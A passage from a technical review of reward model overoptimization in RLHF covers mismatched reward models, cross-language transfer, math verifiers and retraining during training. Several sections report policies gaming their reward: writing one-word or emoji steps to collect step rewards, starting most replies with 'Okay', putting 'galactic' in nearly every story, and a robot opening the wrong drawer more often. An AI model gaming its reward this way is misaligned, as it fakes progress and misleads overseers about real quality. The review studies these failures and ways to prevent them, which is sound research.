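Suppose the average score is 0.4. A mediocre response scores 0.6 and has a probability of 30%, while the best response scores 1 and has a probability of 1%. The logit of the mediocre response then grows at a rate of 0.06 and that of the best response at 0.006. The policy can settle on the mediocre response for a very long time, so a reward model that wrongly gave that response a low score would speed up learning. Best-of-16 doesn't have this problem, because the best response is among the 16 candidates 15% of the time and is chosen whenever it appears.

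More accurate scores can therefore help best-of-n while slowing PPO, the pattern seen with the Llama-based reward models. The theory doesn't explain why a Llama base in particular should have this effect on a Tulu policy. Shang and colleagues also designed accuracy measures that give more weight to the errors that harm training. These measures usually predicted reinforcement learning results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

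Style is another possible explanation. Malik and colleagues gave reward models responses by eight language models to 977 prompts and found a slight but statistically significant preference for models from the reward model's own family. Tulu-based reward models ranked Tulu's responses higher than Llama- and Qwen-based ones did, and the same pattern held for the other two families. The training data didn't explain the preference. Scoring Tulu's style uniformly lower can't affect best-of-16, because all 16 candidates come from Tulu. But PPO can change the policy's style. A Llama-based reward model may reward the policy for sounding more like Llama, while a Tulu-based one may reward it for staying close to its original style, which would reinforce a weak KL penalty. This remains a conjecture, since the preference was measured on fixed responses and not during PPO.

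Some possible causes have more to do with software than with reward models. Llama Instruct and Tulu share a tokenizer but use different markers to separate the user's messages from the model's. If a PPO program passed on the policy's text without converting the markers, a Llama-based reward model would receive input in an unfamiliar format. Many PPO programs also start the value function from a copy of the reward model, as InstructGPT's did. A poor match between the reward model and the policy could then slow learning even if the scores were fine. Either problem would affect PPO but not best-of-16.

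What remains is true extrapolation error, where the reward model misjudges responses unlike any it has seen. A theorem by Shang and colleagues limits how much this can matter early in training. Suppose the proxy and gold scores differ only on a set of responses that the initial policy rarely gives. Training on the proxy and training on the gold score then lead to nearly the same policy up to time T, provided that the initial probability of the whole set is at most

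2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T)).

Here ε is the most that the two policies may differ in the probability of any group of responses, Δ is the largest error, and B is the size of the largest feature vector, the list of numbers that represents a response in their model. With Δ = B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee requires the total probability of misjudged responses to be at most about one in a million at T = 1 and about two in 10^15 at T = 3. The guarantee covers short training runs but soon becomes useless for longer ones.

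The theorem assumes a single prompt and a much simpler policy than a real language model. But it suggests that errors confined to very rare responses can't by themselves explain the Llama result, because the gold score should still have risen normally at first. Extrapolation error could be responsible if it affected moderately unusual responses that PPO reached within its first few updates.

### New prompts for a familiar reward model

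Ivison and colleagues tested reward models on unfamiliar prompts while keeping the policy and reward models in the same family. The policy was Tulu 2 13B, which is built on Llama 2, and all four reward models started from Tulu 2 models with 13 or 70 billion parameters. They trained two reward models only on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses, and two on a larger mix that added math, forum answers and other data. PPO used either UltraFeedback prompts or a set in which math and coding prompts replaced some of them. The table shows average benchmark results, which cover more benchmarks for PPO than for best-of-16.

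| Reward model | Best-of-16 | PPO, UltraFeedback prompts | PPO, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 56.9 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
| 13B, larger mix | 58.3 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 61.1 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70B, larger mix | 60.6 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

The best-of-16 results differ by up to 4.2 points, while the PPO results on UltraFeedback prompts differ by only 1.2. Differences between reward models that affect best-of-16 can therefore have little effect on PPO, even when the base models match. Malik and colleagues found a similar plateau among their nine matched reward models, but this insensitivity doesn't explain the large drop with Llama-based reward models.

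The mixed prompts lowered every PPO result, by 0.3 to 0.7 points. Results fell slightly more with the reward models trained on math and coding data, though they should have fallen less if the reward models' unfamiliarity with the prompts were the cause. Ivison and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the new prompts took the place of training on other tasks.

A narrower experiment gives better evidence of a mismatch. Each PPO run used 20,000 prompts from a single source, and the gold score was accuracy on GSM8K. With prompts from GSM8K's own training set, the 70B reward models raised accuracy from 46% to as much as 62%. With the 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, accuracy was lower when PPO used either of two sets of math prompts than when it used UltraFeedback prompts, although the math prompts were closer to the test. Ivison and colleagues think this reward model may generalize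 poorly to prompts it has not seen. They report only one accuracy for each run, so it is unclear whether the reward model was never useful on math or the policy learned to exploit it.

The largest drop was with a newer policy built on Llama 3 8B. PPO with a 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback raised the policy's average from 61.3 to 65.8 with UltraFeedback prompts, but lowered it to 58.9 with the mixed prompts. The reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6, which accounts for about half of the difference, even though about a fifth of the prompt pool was about math. The same change of prompts lowered the Tulu 2 policy's score by only 0.4 points, so the effect of a prompt mismatch seems to depend heavily on the policy.

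*Boosting Deductive Reasoning with Step Signals in RLHF* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a much smaller change. A program generated logic puzzles from syllogisms, using Greek letters and invented nouns in place of real things so that common sense would not help. Li and colleagues trained the reward model on comparisons of answers to these puzzles and on UltraFeedback. They then ran PPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct with three sets of puzzles, each combined with UltraFeedback prompts. A rule-based checker provided the gold score on 2,000 new puzzles, and they used five public datasets to test logical reasoning more broadly.

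| Puzzles used in PPO | Correct conclusions on new puzzles | Average on public logic datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 6,587 that the reward model had trained on | 69.8% | 49.1% |
| 6,587 drawn from the enlarged set | 67.6% | 47.8% |
| The whole enlarged set of 20,000 | 75.9% | 42.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that PPO works better on prompts from the reward model's training data because the reward model's scores are more accurate on those prompts. The evidence is weak, because the 2.2-point difference on new puzzles has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and training on the replacement puzzles gave better results on three of the five public datasets. The shift in prompts was also very small. The same program generated all the puzzles, and if the replacements were a random sample of the 20,000, about a third of them were already in the reward model's training data.

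Using all 20,000 puzzles had a larger effect. Accuracy on new puzzles rose by 6 points, so the reward model's scores were still useful on puzzles it had not trained on. The average on the public datasets fell by nearly 7 points, which Li and colleagues attribute to overfitting to their own kind of puzzle. These final results don't distinguish between a policy that exploited errors in the reward model and one that became too specialized. The experiment also has no best-of-n results.

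### Declines under both methods in GRAM

*GRAM* comes closer to tracing curves for both methods. It tested its own generative reward model alongside several conventional and generative baselines, all trained on a general preference dataset called Unified-Feedback. The gold score came from a separate reward model trained on preferences from AlpacaFarm, a dataset closely related to the test prompts.

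The best-of-n experiments used n up to 244, a KL divergence of 4.5 nats. The baselines' gold scores began to fall beyond about 3 nats, or n of about 54. Under PPO, their gold scores began to fall early in training while the proxy scores rose. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning is more likely than best-of-n to exploit the reward model.

The two declines are hard to compare because the paper reports one by KL divergence and the other by training progress. KL divergence can rise by many nats quickly under PPO, so a decline early in training could still occur beyond 3 nats. The best-of-n graphs also show a "proxy score" from a separate reward model, not the one used to select the responses.

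The two tests also used different policies. Best-of-n used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was also the starting point for the 8B reward models. PPO used a policy made from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, because Meta had not published how it trained the Instruct version. The PPO test therefore paired the 8B reward models with a policy trained separately from the same pretrained model, much like the mismatched runs of Malik and colleagues. Some of the earlier decline under PPO may come from this mismatch rather than from PPO itself.

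## Reward models carried to another language or task

*Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) found that using a reward model in a language other than the one it was trained on did little harm under either best-of-n or PPO. This mismatch is much bigger than the one between Llama and Tulu, because a policy's Turkish output shares few words with English training data.

### Scoring one language with a reward model from another

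Wu and colleagues trained summarization reward models in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, using people's ratings of single summaries as good or bad. Each reward model then scored summaries in all six languages. They did the same for dialogue in English, Spanish and Russian, but trained on comparisons between responses. Within each task, all the policies and reward models came from one multilingual base model, so the reward models differed mainly in the language of their training data.

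The gold score is a win rate, the share of cases in which a judge preferred the optimized policy's response to the base policy's, so 50% means no improvement. The judges were two language models, PaLM-2-L and GPT-4, and people, who judged only English and Spanish. These are averages over the language pairs:

| Task and method | Judge | Reward model in the policy's language | Reward model in another language |
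|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best-of-64 | PaLM-2-L | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| Summaries, best-of-64 | GPT-4 | 58.6% | 58.4% |
| Summaries, best-of-64 | People | 65.0% | 61.2% |
| Summaries, PPO | GPT-4 | 59.0% | 58.4% |
| Summaries, PPO | People | 62.1% | 63.5% |
| Dialogue, best-of-64 | PaLM-2-L | 59.3% | 58.2% |
| Dialogue, best-of-64 | GPT-4 | 52.9% | 54.2% |
| Dialogue, best-of-64 | People | 62.0% | 61.7% |
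| Dialogue, PPO | PaLM-2-L | 52.2% | 51.6% |
| Dialogue, PPO | GPT-4 | 51.6% | 51.0% |

The largest gap was 3.8 points, in the human ratings of best-of-64 summaries, and it could be due to chance because people judged only about 100 examples per language pair. PPO hardly improved dialogue even with a reward model in the target language, so those two rows provide little evidence about transfer.

Individual pairs varied much more than the averages. For best-of-64 summaries judged by PaLM-2-L, the foreign reward model beat the native one in 17 of 30 pairs. In four pairs, the summaries it chose lost to the base policy's more often than they won, with win rates of 46.5% to 48.2%. All four combined a Russian or Vietnamese reward model with a German or English policy.

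The Vietnamese reward model did much better under PPO than under best-of-64. With the English policy, its win rate was 61.8% versus 48.2% when judged by PaLM-2-L, and 66.2% versus 52.3% when judged by people. Malik and colleagues found the reverse with Llama-based reward models, which did best under best-of-16 and worst under PPO. Evidently, neither method is always better for a mismatched reward model.

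### Less accurate but just as useful

On held-out summary ratings, the reward models' accuracy averaged 70.2% in the language they were trained on and 66.7% in other languages. Always guessing the more common rating would give 59.1%, so the reward models lost about a third of their advantage over guessing when used in another language. The loss was similar in LeVine and colleagues' translation test. Here, however, the win rates did not fall along with accuracy.

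One possible reason is that these ratings are absolute. A reward model that scores every German summary a little too low will misclassify some good ones as bad, but it can still put them in the right order, and best-of-n uses only the order. Accuracy was also a poor predictor of which foreign reward model would work best for a given target language. The models' rankings by accuracy and by win rate had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of only 0.1.

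### Is a foreign reward model harder to exploit?

Wu and colleagues suggest that a language mismatch can act as regularization by keeping the policy from fitting the reward model's quirks. If a Spanish reward model has learned to favor certain Spanish words for no good reason, a Spanish policy can raise its score by using them. A German policy rarely produces those words, so the error does little damage. This would explain how a foreign-language reward model can beat a native one.

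The paper supports this idea with a regression that predicts each summary's score from its word counts. Word counts explained 65% of the variance in scores when the reward model and the summary were in the same language, and 63% when they were not. The paper gives no margin of error for this tiny difference. The 63% is arguably evidence against the explanation, because scores depend on the policy's choice of words almost as much when the languages differ as when they match. The regression also can't distinguish words that the reward model wrongly favors from words that good summaries contain.

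A second piece of evidence comes from translated training data. Wu and colleagues machine-translated each set of ratings into the policy's language and trained new reward models on the result. The new reward models contain roughly the same information as the foreign ones, but in words that the policy uses, so they should be easier to exploit. Under best-of-64, their average win rate was 57.5%, against 58.8% for the untranslated reward models. Translation errors could account for the 1.3-point gap, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The effect of translation also varied by language. With an English reward model and a Vietnamese policy, it lowered the win rate from 63.1% to 53.1%. For English policies, it raised the average from 49.9% to 51.5%, contrary to the explanation.

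Wu and colleagues also point out that policies trained with a reward model from another language beat those trained with a same-language reward model less often when the judge is the reward model in the policy's language. They take this as a sign that such a judge shares the quirks of the same-language reward model used in training. But the same-language runs were optimizing that judge's score, so they would tend to win on it anyway.

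A simpler explanation is that the reward models differed in quality. The English one was trained on 14,031 ratings, and the others on between 7,679 and 8,741. With PaLM-2-L as the judge, the English model was the best choice under best-of-64 for all six languages. All five reward models trained on other languages beat the Russian one on Russian summaries, as one would expect if the Russian model was weak.

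If regularization explained the foreign reward models' advantage, that advantage should grow as optimization gets stronger. Testing this requires full curves, but these win rates come from one value of n and the end of each PPO run. Wu and colleagues compared win rates with KL divergence, found no clear relation, and concluded that there was no overoptimization. But best-of-64 has the same nominal divergence, 3.17 nats, for every pair. The PPO summarization policies ended between 0.01 and 4.37 nats from their base policies, with an average of 1.4, and none of the Russian ones exceeded 0.15. Each point also comes from a different combination of policy and reward model, so the points don't trace a curve. The study supports the claim that reward models transfer between languages under light optimization, but it doesn't show where the gold score would peak.

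### Verifiers on harder math problems

In mathematics, a reward model that estimates whether a solution is correct is often called a verifier. An outcome verifier predicts whether the final answer will be right, and a process verifier scores each step. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes distribution shift caused by unfamiliar questions from shift caused by unfamiliar solution steps written by a different model.

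When the policy gets fewer problems right because they are harder, a smaller share of the verifier's top-scoring solutions is correct, even if the verifier gets no worse. Suppose the verifier gives its top score to every correct solution and to 2% of the wrong ones. If 60% of the policy's solutions are correct, about 99% of the top-scoring solutions are correct. If only 2% of the policy's solutions are correct, that share drops to about half. A drop in this share on harder problems therefore doesn't by itself show that the verifier generalizes badly.

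In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) separated the effect of a problem's difficulty from the effect of its being unfamiliar to the verifier. They used the MATH dataset, which grades problems from level 1 to level 5. They trained some verifiers on all five levels and others with either level 4 or level 5 left out, then tested both kinds on the same level.

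Their search method applies the verifier while the policy is still writing a solution. At each step the policy proposes several continuations, and the search keeps those the verifier scores highest. The gold score is coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. The table shows coverage under search minus coverage from the same number of independent solutions, in percentage points, for policies based on DeepSeekMath 7B.

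| Verifier | Solutions | Level 4, in training | Level 4, left out | Level 5, in training | Level 5, left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | +17.7 | +14.1 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Outcome | 32 | −19.3 | −25.8 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process | 1 | +13.5 | +8.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process | 32 | −43.8 | −46.1 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

Search helped with one solution, but with 32 it did much worse than independent sampling, even on levels included in training, because the verifier often discarded every path that could still have led to the right answer. Leaving a level out of training lowered the outcome verifier's results by another 6.5 to 8.9 points at 32 solutions. The additional drop for the process verifier was only 1.3 to 2.3 points, which is negligible with roughly 130 problems per level. The policy wasn't trained on the omitted level either, so the verifier may not be responsible for the whole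 effect.

The negative numbers mean that coverage rose more slowly with the number of solutions than it did under independent sampling, not that it fell. In a separate test that comes closer to overoptimization, Yu and colleagues kept eight paths throughout but chose them from a growing number of candidates, which makes the selection stricter. Coverage then stopped improving and sometimes declined. Coverage does not measure how often best-of-n would return a correct answer, since that requires picking a single solution.

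Relying less on the verifier helped most on unfamiliar problems. When the search chose paths at random, with only a mild preference for high scores, it kept a workable path more often, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on each of the left-out levels. These gains are for single selection steps, not final accuracy. The method resembles the soft best-of-n that Aminian and colleagues analyzed.

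### From easy problems to hard ones

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on MATH levels 1 to 3 and used them on levels 4 and 5, both to select solutions and for reinforcement learning, in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. Selection helped, but best-of-n did worse than weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer. Sun and colleagues suspect that best-of-n was overoptimizing. A single overrated solution can win under best-of-n, but in a weighted vote its score would have to exceed the combined scores of all the solutions that agree on another answer.

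In a test on coding problems, a reward model trained on introductory exercises chose among programs written by a 34-billion-parameter policy. On interview-level problems, average accuracy rose from 14.5% with one sample to 21.3% with four and 25.8% with 16. On competition problems, it was 4.4% with one sample, 10.5% with four and 10.0% with 16. The lack of improvement from four to 16 samples could be a plateau or just noise, since the test used only 100 competition problems and at most 16 samples per problem.

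The PPO results are accuracies at the best checkpoint, so they would not show a later decline. In the stronger of two setups, the policy solved 39 of the 262 hard problems in the test set before reinforcement learning. PPO on easy problems with checked answers raised this to 40, and PPO on problems of all levels with the process reward model raised it to 42. The reward model did no visible harm under PPO, but most of the improvement was on easy problems.

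Iterative DPO, which repeats DPO on newly written solutions, was less robust. With the same reward model, it solved 42 hard problems after training on only easy ones, but 28 after training that included hard ones. The policy had solved more than 28 before reinforcement learning, so training on problems beyond the reward model's range made it worse at those problems.

Other evidence comes from single values of n. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) reports that a process verifier kept its advantage at best-of-100 on 224 new science and math exam questions, which were a modest shift from its training distribution. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), best-of-64 with a 7-billion-parameter verifier beat majority vote by 3.6 points on MATH but by only 0.3 on the harder OlympiadBench.

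*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) reports that verifiers trained on a weaker model's solutions brought smaller gains with a stronger policy, and suggests mislabeled steps as one reason. Automatic labeling often judges a step by whether a model can reach the right answer from there, and a weak model may fail even after a good step. A verifier trained on such labels would penalize the stronger policy for correct steps that the weaker model couldn't follow.

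A policy trained with PPO can also exploit a verifier that starts out well matched to it. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a process verifier with the policy's own base model and added its step scores to a reward for correct answers. The policy learned to write many trivial steps, some only a single word or an emoji, because every step earned more reward. Accuracy ended up lower than with the correctness reward alone. In best-of-n selection, Sun and colleagues scored each solution by its lowest step score instead of the sum, so extra steps could not raise its score. How a method combines step scores can therefore matter as much as the verifier's training data.

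### Predicting reinforcement learning from the initial policy's samples

A developer could check a borrowed reward model before running PPO if the initial policy's outputs show which errors training will amplify. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on robots. Their main reward model, Robometer, is a general-purpose model that estimates from camera images whether the robot has done what it was told.

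In one task, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. PPO training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 points, from 17.2%, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's measure of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6. The Robometer result does not meet the definition of overoptimization used for language models, because the gold score was still rising, but the training did harm by making the robot open the wrong drawer more often.

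To predict this, Luo, Xu and colleagues took 512 attempts by the initial policy and reweighted them by tilting, the method that Aouad and colleagues found to agree closely with best-of-n. They set its strength so that the weighted average score rose by as much as it had in training. They did not run best-of-n itself. The changes are in percentage points:

| Initial policy and reward | Success, predicted | Success, measured | Wrong drawer, predicted | Wrong drawer, measured |
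|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1, Robometer | +9.7 | +10.0 | +7.2 | +10.2 |
| Policy 1, simulator's measure | +14.3 | +14.5 | −2.5 | +1.9 |
| Policy 2, Robometer | +4.1 | +8.4 | +3.9 | +3.8 |
| Policy 2, classifier trained on outcomes | +33.3 | +15.9 | −5.8 | −1.1 |

The predictions had the right direction for every statistically significant change, though some were off by a factor of two. They relied on the score gain from the finished run, so they covered the mix of outcomes but not how much training would raise the score. Even so, the agreement is surprising because PPO moved the policy by more than 2 nats for each of the 75 decisions in an attempt. Much of that movement probably had little effect on which drawer the robot opened.

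The prediction follows because weak optimization makes an outcome more common if its average score is above the overall average. A failure can therefore become more common even when the reward model ranks successes highest. With the first policy, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Most failed attempts achieved very little and scored close to zero, so PPO replaced them with both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

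The highest scores matter more under stronger optimization. In one experiment, the policy could choose only among 24 fixed sources of random noise for its movements. Training with GRPO against Robometer cut successes from 12 to 4 out of 64 in one run and from 10 to 4 in another, while wrong-drawer failures rose to more than 50 in both. This is ordinary overoptimization, which the weighted samples also predicted.

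A second task shows where simple selection fails as a guide. The robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy, and the initial policy chose between the cubes mostly by position. Luo, Xu and colleagues predicted the results for three arrangements before training. In the arrangement where they expected trouble, the share of attempts in which the robot stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two, it fell from 18% to zero, as predicted.

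One of those two arrangements mixed decoys of two colors. Reweighting the attempts separately for each situation would have wrongly predicted more errors with the near-red decoy, because the policy learned a single preference for one position and applied it to both colors. Reinforcement learning changes one set of weights, so what it learns on some prompts carries over to others. Best-of-n can choose separately for each prompt, so it may not reproduce this effect of PPO.

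### Which mismatches do harm

The size of a mismatch is a poor predictor of the harm it does. Under PPO, a change of language did less damage than the much milder switch from Tulu to Llama. The qualities of a good summary are much the same in any language, and a multilingual base model can recognize them in all of them. A verifier trained on easy problems or a weak model's solutions lacks that advantage, because its training data may contain none of the reasoning that a hard problem needs.

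Harm is also more likely when good responses are rare and some type of bad response scores well above the policy's other failures. A developer can check for this by labeling a sample of the base policy's outputs and comparing the average scores of each type of failure. In the robot experiments, this check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run, and gave the right answer in all nine cases. It would not have caught the strings of trivial steps in Gao, Xu and colleagues' experiment if the base policy never wrote them, so it is a better safeguard for best-of-n than for PPO.

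## Drift during reinforcement learning and retraining the reward model

A reward model that matches the policy at the start can go out of date, because reinforcement learning changes the responses it has to score. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps with a variant of GRPO, once as a clinical counselor and once as a story writer. The share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The reward scores kept rising, while scores on separate benchmarks peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 for counseling and from 58.9 to 54.8 for stories.

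Best-of-n can't drift like this, because it selects among the base policy's replies without changing the policy. If one in 1,000 of those replies began with "Okay", best-of-n would need an n of more than 900 to raise that share to 60%, even if the reward model always ranked such replies first. Under PPO or GRPO, each update makes such replies more common in the next batch.

One remedy is to update the reward model along with the policy. In a math experiment in *Cooper* (2025), scores from a fixed reward model jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120, and accuracy on the test set MATH500 fell from 58% to below 52%. When the reward model was also updated, accuracy kept improving and ended at 58.05%. Updating prevented the collapse but barely raised accuracy above the best reached with the fixed reward model.

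### Why more old comparisons may not help

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that drift can make a reward model wrong even with unlimited training data. This happens when no setting of the model's weights reproduces the true reward exactly, because the best fit then depends on which responses the data contain.

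Suppose answers of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words have gold scores of 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5, and the reward model can only add a fixed number of points per 100 words. If the base policy writes answers of 100 and 200 words, the best fit is +3 points. This is exactly right for those answers, so more comparisons of them would not change it. Optimization then lengthens the answers to 400 and 500 words, where the correct figure is −3, and the reward model wrongly ranks every 500-word answer above every 400-word one.

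A reward model that could represent the whole curve would not have this problem, provided it had unlimited data and the base policy occasionally wrote long answers. It would learn the correct score of every answer the base policy ever gives, and those scores would stay correct if some of the answers later became more common. Real reward models are far more flexible than a straight line and have limited data, so it is unclear how much of their error comes from this cause.

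### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues' remedy is importance weighting, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. Each old comparison counts in proportion to

w = [π(y₁|x) / π_base(y₁|x)] × [π(y₂|x) / π_base(y₂|x)],

the product of the two responses' density ratios. If 1% of the base policy's answers are long and the current policy writes only long ones, a comparison of two long answers gets a weight of around 10,000 and all others get zero. The fit then moves from +3 to −3 without any new labels.

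An exact correction would require retraining after every policy update, which is too expensive. The practical version works in stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model on comparisons of the base policy's responses.
2. Run PPO against it for k updates. (In the main experiments, a stage lasted 100,000 training samples.)
3. Compute the probability of every response in the comparison data under the current policy, and divide it by its probability under the base policy.
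4. Retrain the reward model on the same comparisons with the resulting weights.
5. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and reset the value function and the optimizer's stored state.
6. Run PPO for another k updates, then return to step 3.

The reference moves because, after reweighting, the reward model should be most accurate near the current policy.

The difficulty is that the weighted fit can have high variance. In the example, only one comparison in 10,000 involves two long answers, so a dataset of 10,000 comparisons would contain about one, and the new fit would depend entirely on its label. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the retrained model's loss on the current policy's responses exceeds the best achievable loss by at most W times an amount that typically shrinks like 1/√N, where W is the largest weight and N is the number of comparisons. If W grows tenfold,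 the same guarantee requires 100 times as many comparisons.

A rough measure of how much information remains is the number of comparisons, N, divided by the average of w². For the exact KL-penalized optimum with normally distributed proxy scores, the average of w² for a pair of responses is e^(4·KL). The 278,496 comparisons that Ackermann and colleagues had would then be equivalent to about 5,100 at a KL divergence of 1 nat, 93 at 2 nats, and less than one at 3.17 nats, the divergence of best-of-64. For best-of-64 itself, whose density ratios never exceed 64, the same data would still be equivalent to about 270 comparisons. The policies in the experiments moved tens of nats from the base policy.

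Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights drastically. In all their language experiments they used

[P_current / (0.9·P_base + 0.1·P_current)]^0.001,

where P is the probability of the pair of responses. The largest possible weight is then 1.002, and a pair that has become a million times less likely keeps a weight of 0.986. (They suggest that a power of 0.001 roughly amounts to taking the geometric mean of the ratios for single tokens. For responses of 106 tokens, that would need a power of about 0.009.) With weights this even, the retrained reward model must be very close to an ordinary one fitted to the old data.

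### Where the improvement came from

The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model supplied both the training labels and the gold scores. The table shows how often this model preferred the policy's response to the dataset's reference response.

| Policy and task | Base policy | DPO | PPO | One retraining | Two retrainings |
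|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries (GRPO instead of PPO) | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

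With two retrainings, the method also beat a weighted form of DPO and a method that retrains the reward model on new responses with automatically generated labels. Only the first row averages several runs. For that setting, Ackermann and colleagues also show full training curves, in which their method matched PPO until the first retraining and then pulled ahead, while PPO's gold score leveled off. The curves are therefore stronger evidence that the method helps when the gold score has stopped rising than that it helps when the score is falling. In a single run with more stages, the win rate reached 74.4% after three retrainings and 74.9% after four.

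Most of the improvement seems to come from moving the KL reference. In single runs with Pythia 1B, ordinary PPO reached 59.6%, PPO with the original reward model but a new reference reached 67.5%, and the full method with one retraining reached 68.6%. The 1.1-point difference between the last two is well within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 2.9 points in the main experiment. The full method with two retrainings reached 71.7%, but the paper doesn't specify how often the control run moved its reference, so this comparison may not be fair.

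The experiments lack a control that retrains the reward model with equal weights. A fresh reward model might help even without weighting, if its accidental errors differ from those the policy has learned to exploit. Raising the power from 0.001 to as much as 0.03, which makes the weights less even, gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3% with no clear trend.

A toy experiment is better evidence for the weighting itself. The policy chose points on a plane, and the reward model was a network with four hidden units, too small to represent the true reward. Under ordinary PPO, the true reward rose and then fell. With unflattened weights, the policy came close to the optimum in three stages.

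### A formula for retraining with fresh labels

The more direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses. Gao and colleagues used their fitted PPO curve to predict what this should achieve. Suppose training covers a total distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) in k equal rounds, each with a newly trained reward model. One round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The k rounds together give

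R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k),

which is β·d·log k more than a single reward model would deliver over the same distance. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four.

The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds. The second assumption is plausible because KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds because the fitted curve must break down at short distances. If it held there, its infinite initial slope would imply unlimited improvement from splitting a fixed distance into more and more rounds.

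The formula also implies that after k rounds the peak is k times as high and at k times the distance. Four rounds would quadruple the largest gain, at 16 times the KL divergence. Such constant returns seem unlikely, because a policy that already writes good responses has less room to improve. This was true of the larger policy in the 2022 experiments.

### Four rounds in practice

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF and plotted full curves of gold score against KL divergence. The policy was a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, most of the reward models had 70 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled the pairs of answers, and PPO ran for 6,000 steps against a new reward model.

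In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth round, when PPO restarted from the base policy each round, the score stayed positive even at high KL divergences. The improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. This slowdown contradicts the constant returns that the formula implies, although the experiment was not designed to test it.

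Wolf and colleagues compared three ways to use the accumulated data: pooling all comparisons, drawing a sample from all rounds, and using only the latest comparisons. The last two kept the amount of data constant. Pooling worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But by the fourth round the pooled reward model had four times as much data as the first one, which explains part of its advantage.

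Training on only the latest comparisons is the most informative option for studying distribution shift. Under this option, the fourth reward model had as many comparisons as the first, but they came from an optimized policy. PPO restarted from the base policy, so the policy's initial outputs were distributed differently from the reward model's training data. Even so, the first round's collapse did not recur. Data from the distribution the policy moves toward can evidently be more useful for training than data from the one it starts with, as the product of density ratios suggests. This result comes from four runs, compared with eight for the other options.

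Discarding old comparisons could in principle cause a cycle. In the word-count example, a reward model fitted only to long answers subtracts 3 points per 100 words. A policy trained against it would write very short answers, and the next reward model would give longer answers higher scores again. Pooling equal numbers of both kinds of comparison gives a slope of zero, which stops the cycle but gives the policy no guidance on length. Wolf and colleagues don't report such a cycle, but they explain why a standard convergence theorem for repeated retraining doesn't apply. The theorem requires that a small change in the reward model cause only a small change in the policy's responses, and PPO doesn't ensure this.

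The policy's starting point mattered even more. Restarting from the base policy was the most reliable choice. Continuing from the previous round's policy was the worst, and the average gold score didn't get above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from an average of the previous policy's weights and that policy's starting weights led to steady improvement, but did not recover runs that had badly overoptimized.

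This apparently serious failure did not come from a fair test of Gao and colleagues' formula, which assumes that each round continues from the last. Wolf and colleagues ran every round for the full 6,000 steps, long enough to overoptimize, whereas a fair test would stop each round near its peak. The responses had also become less varied, which left PPO with fewer alternatives to learn from.

Retraining can also fail because pairwise comparisons don't reveal the problem. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the undesirable behaviors that had emerged, but the policy still learned to exploit it. They point out that one reply beginning with "Okay" is harmless, but that it becomes a problem when most replies do. A labeler comparing two replies has no reason to object, and a reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect the repetition.

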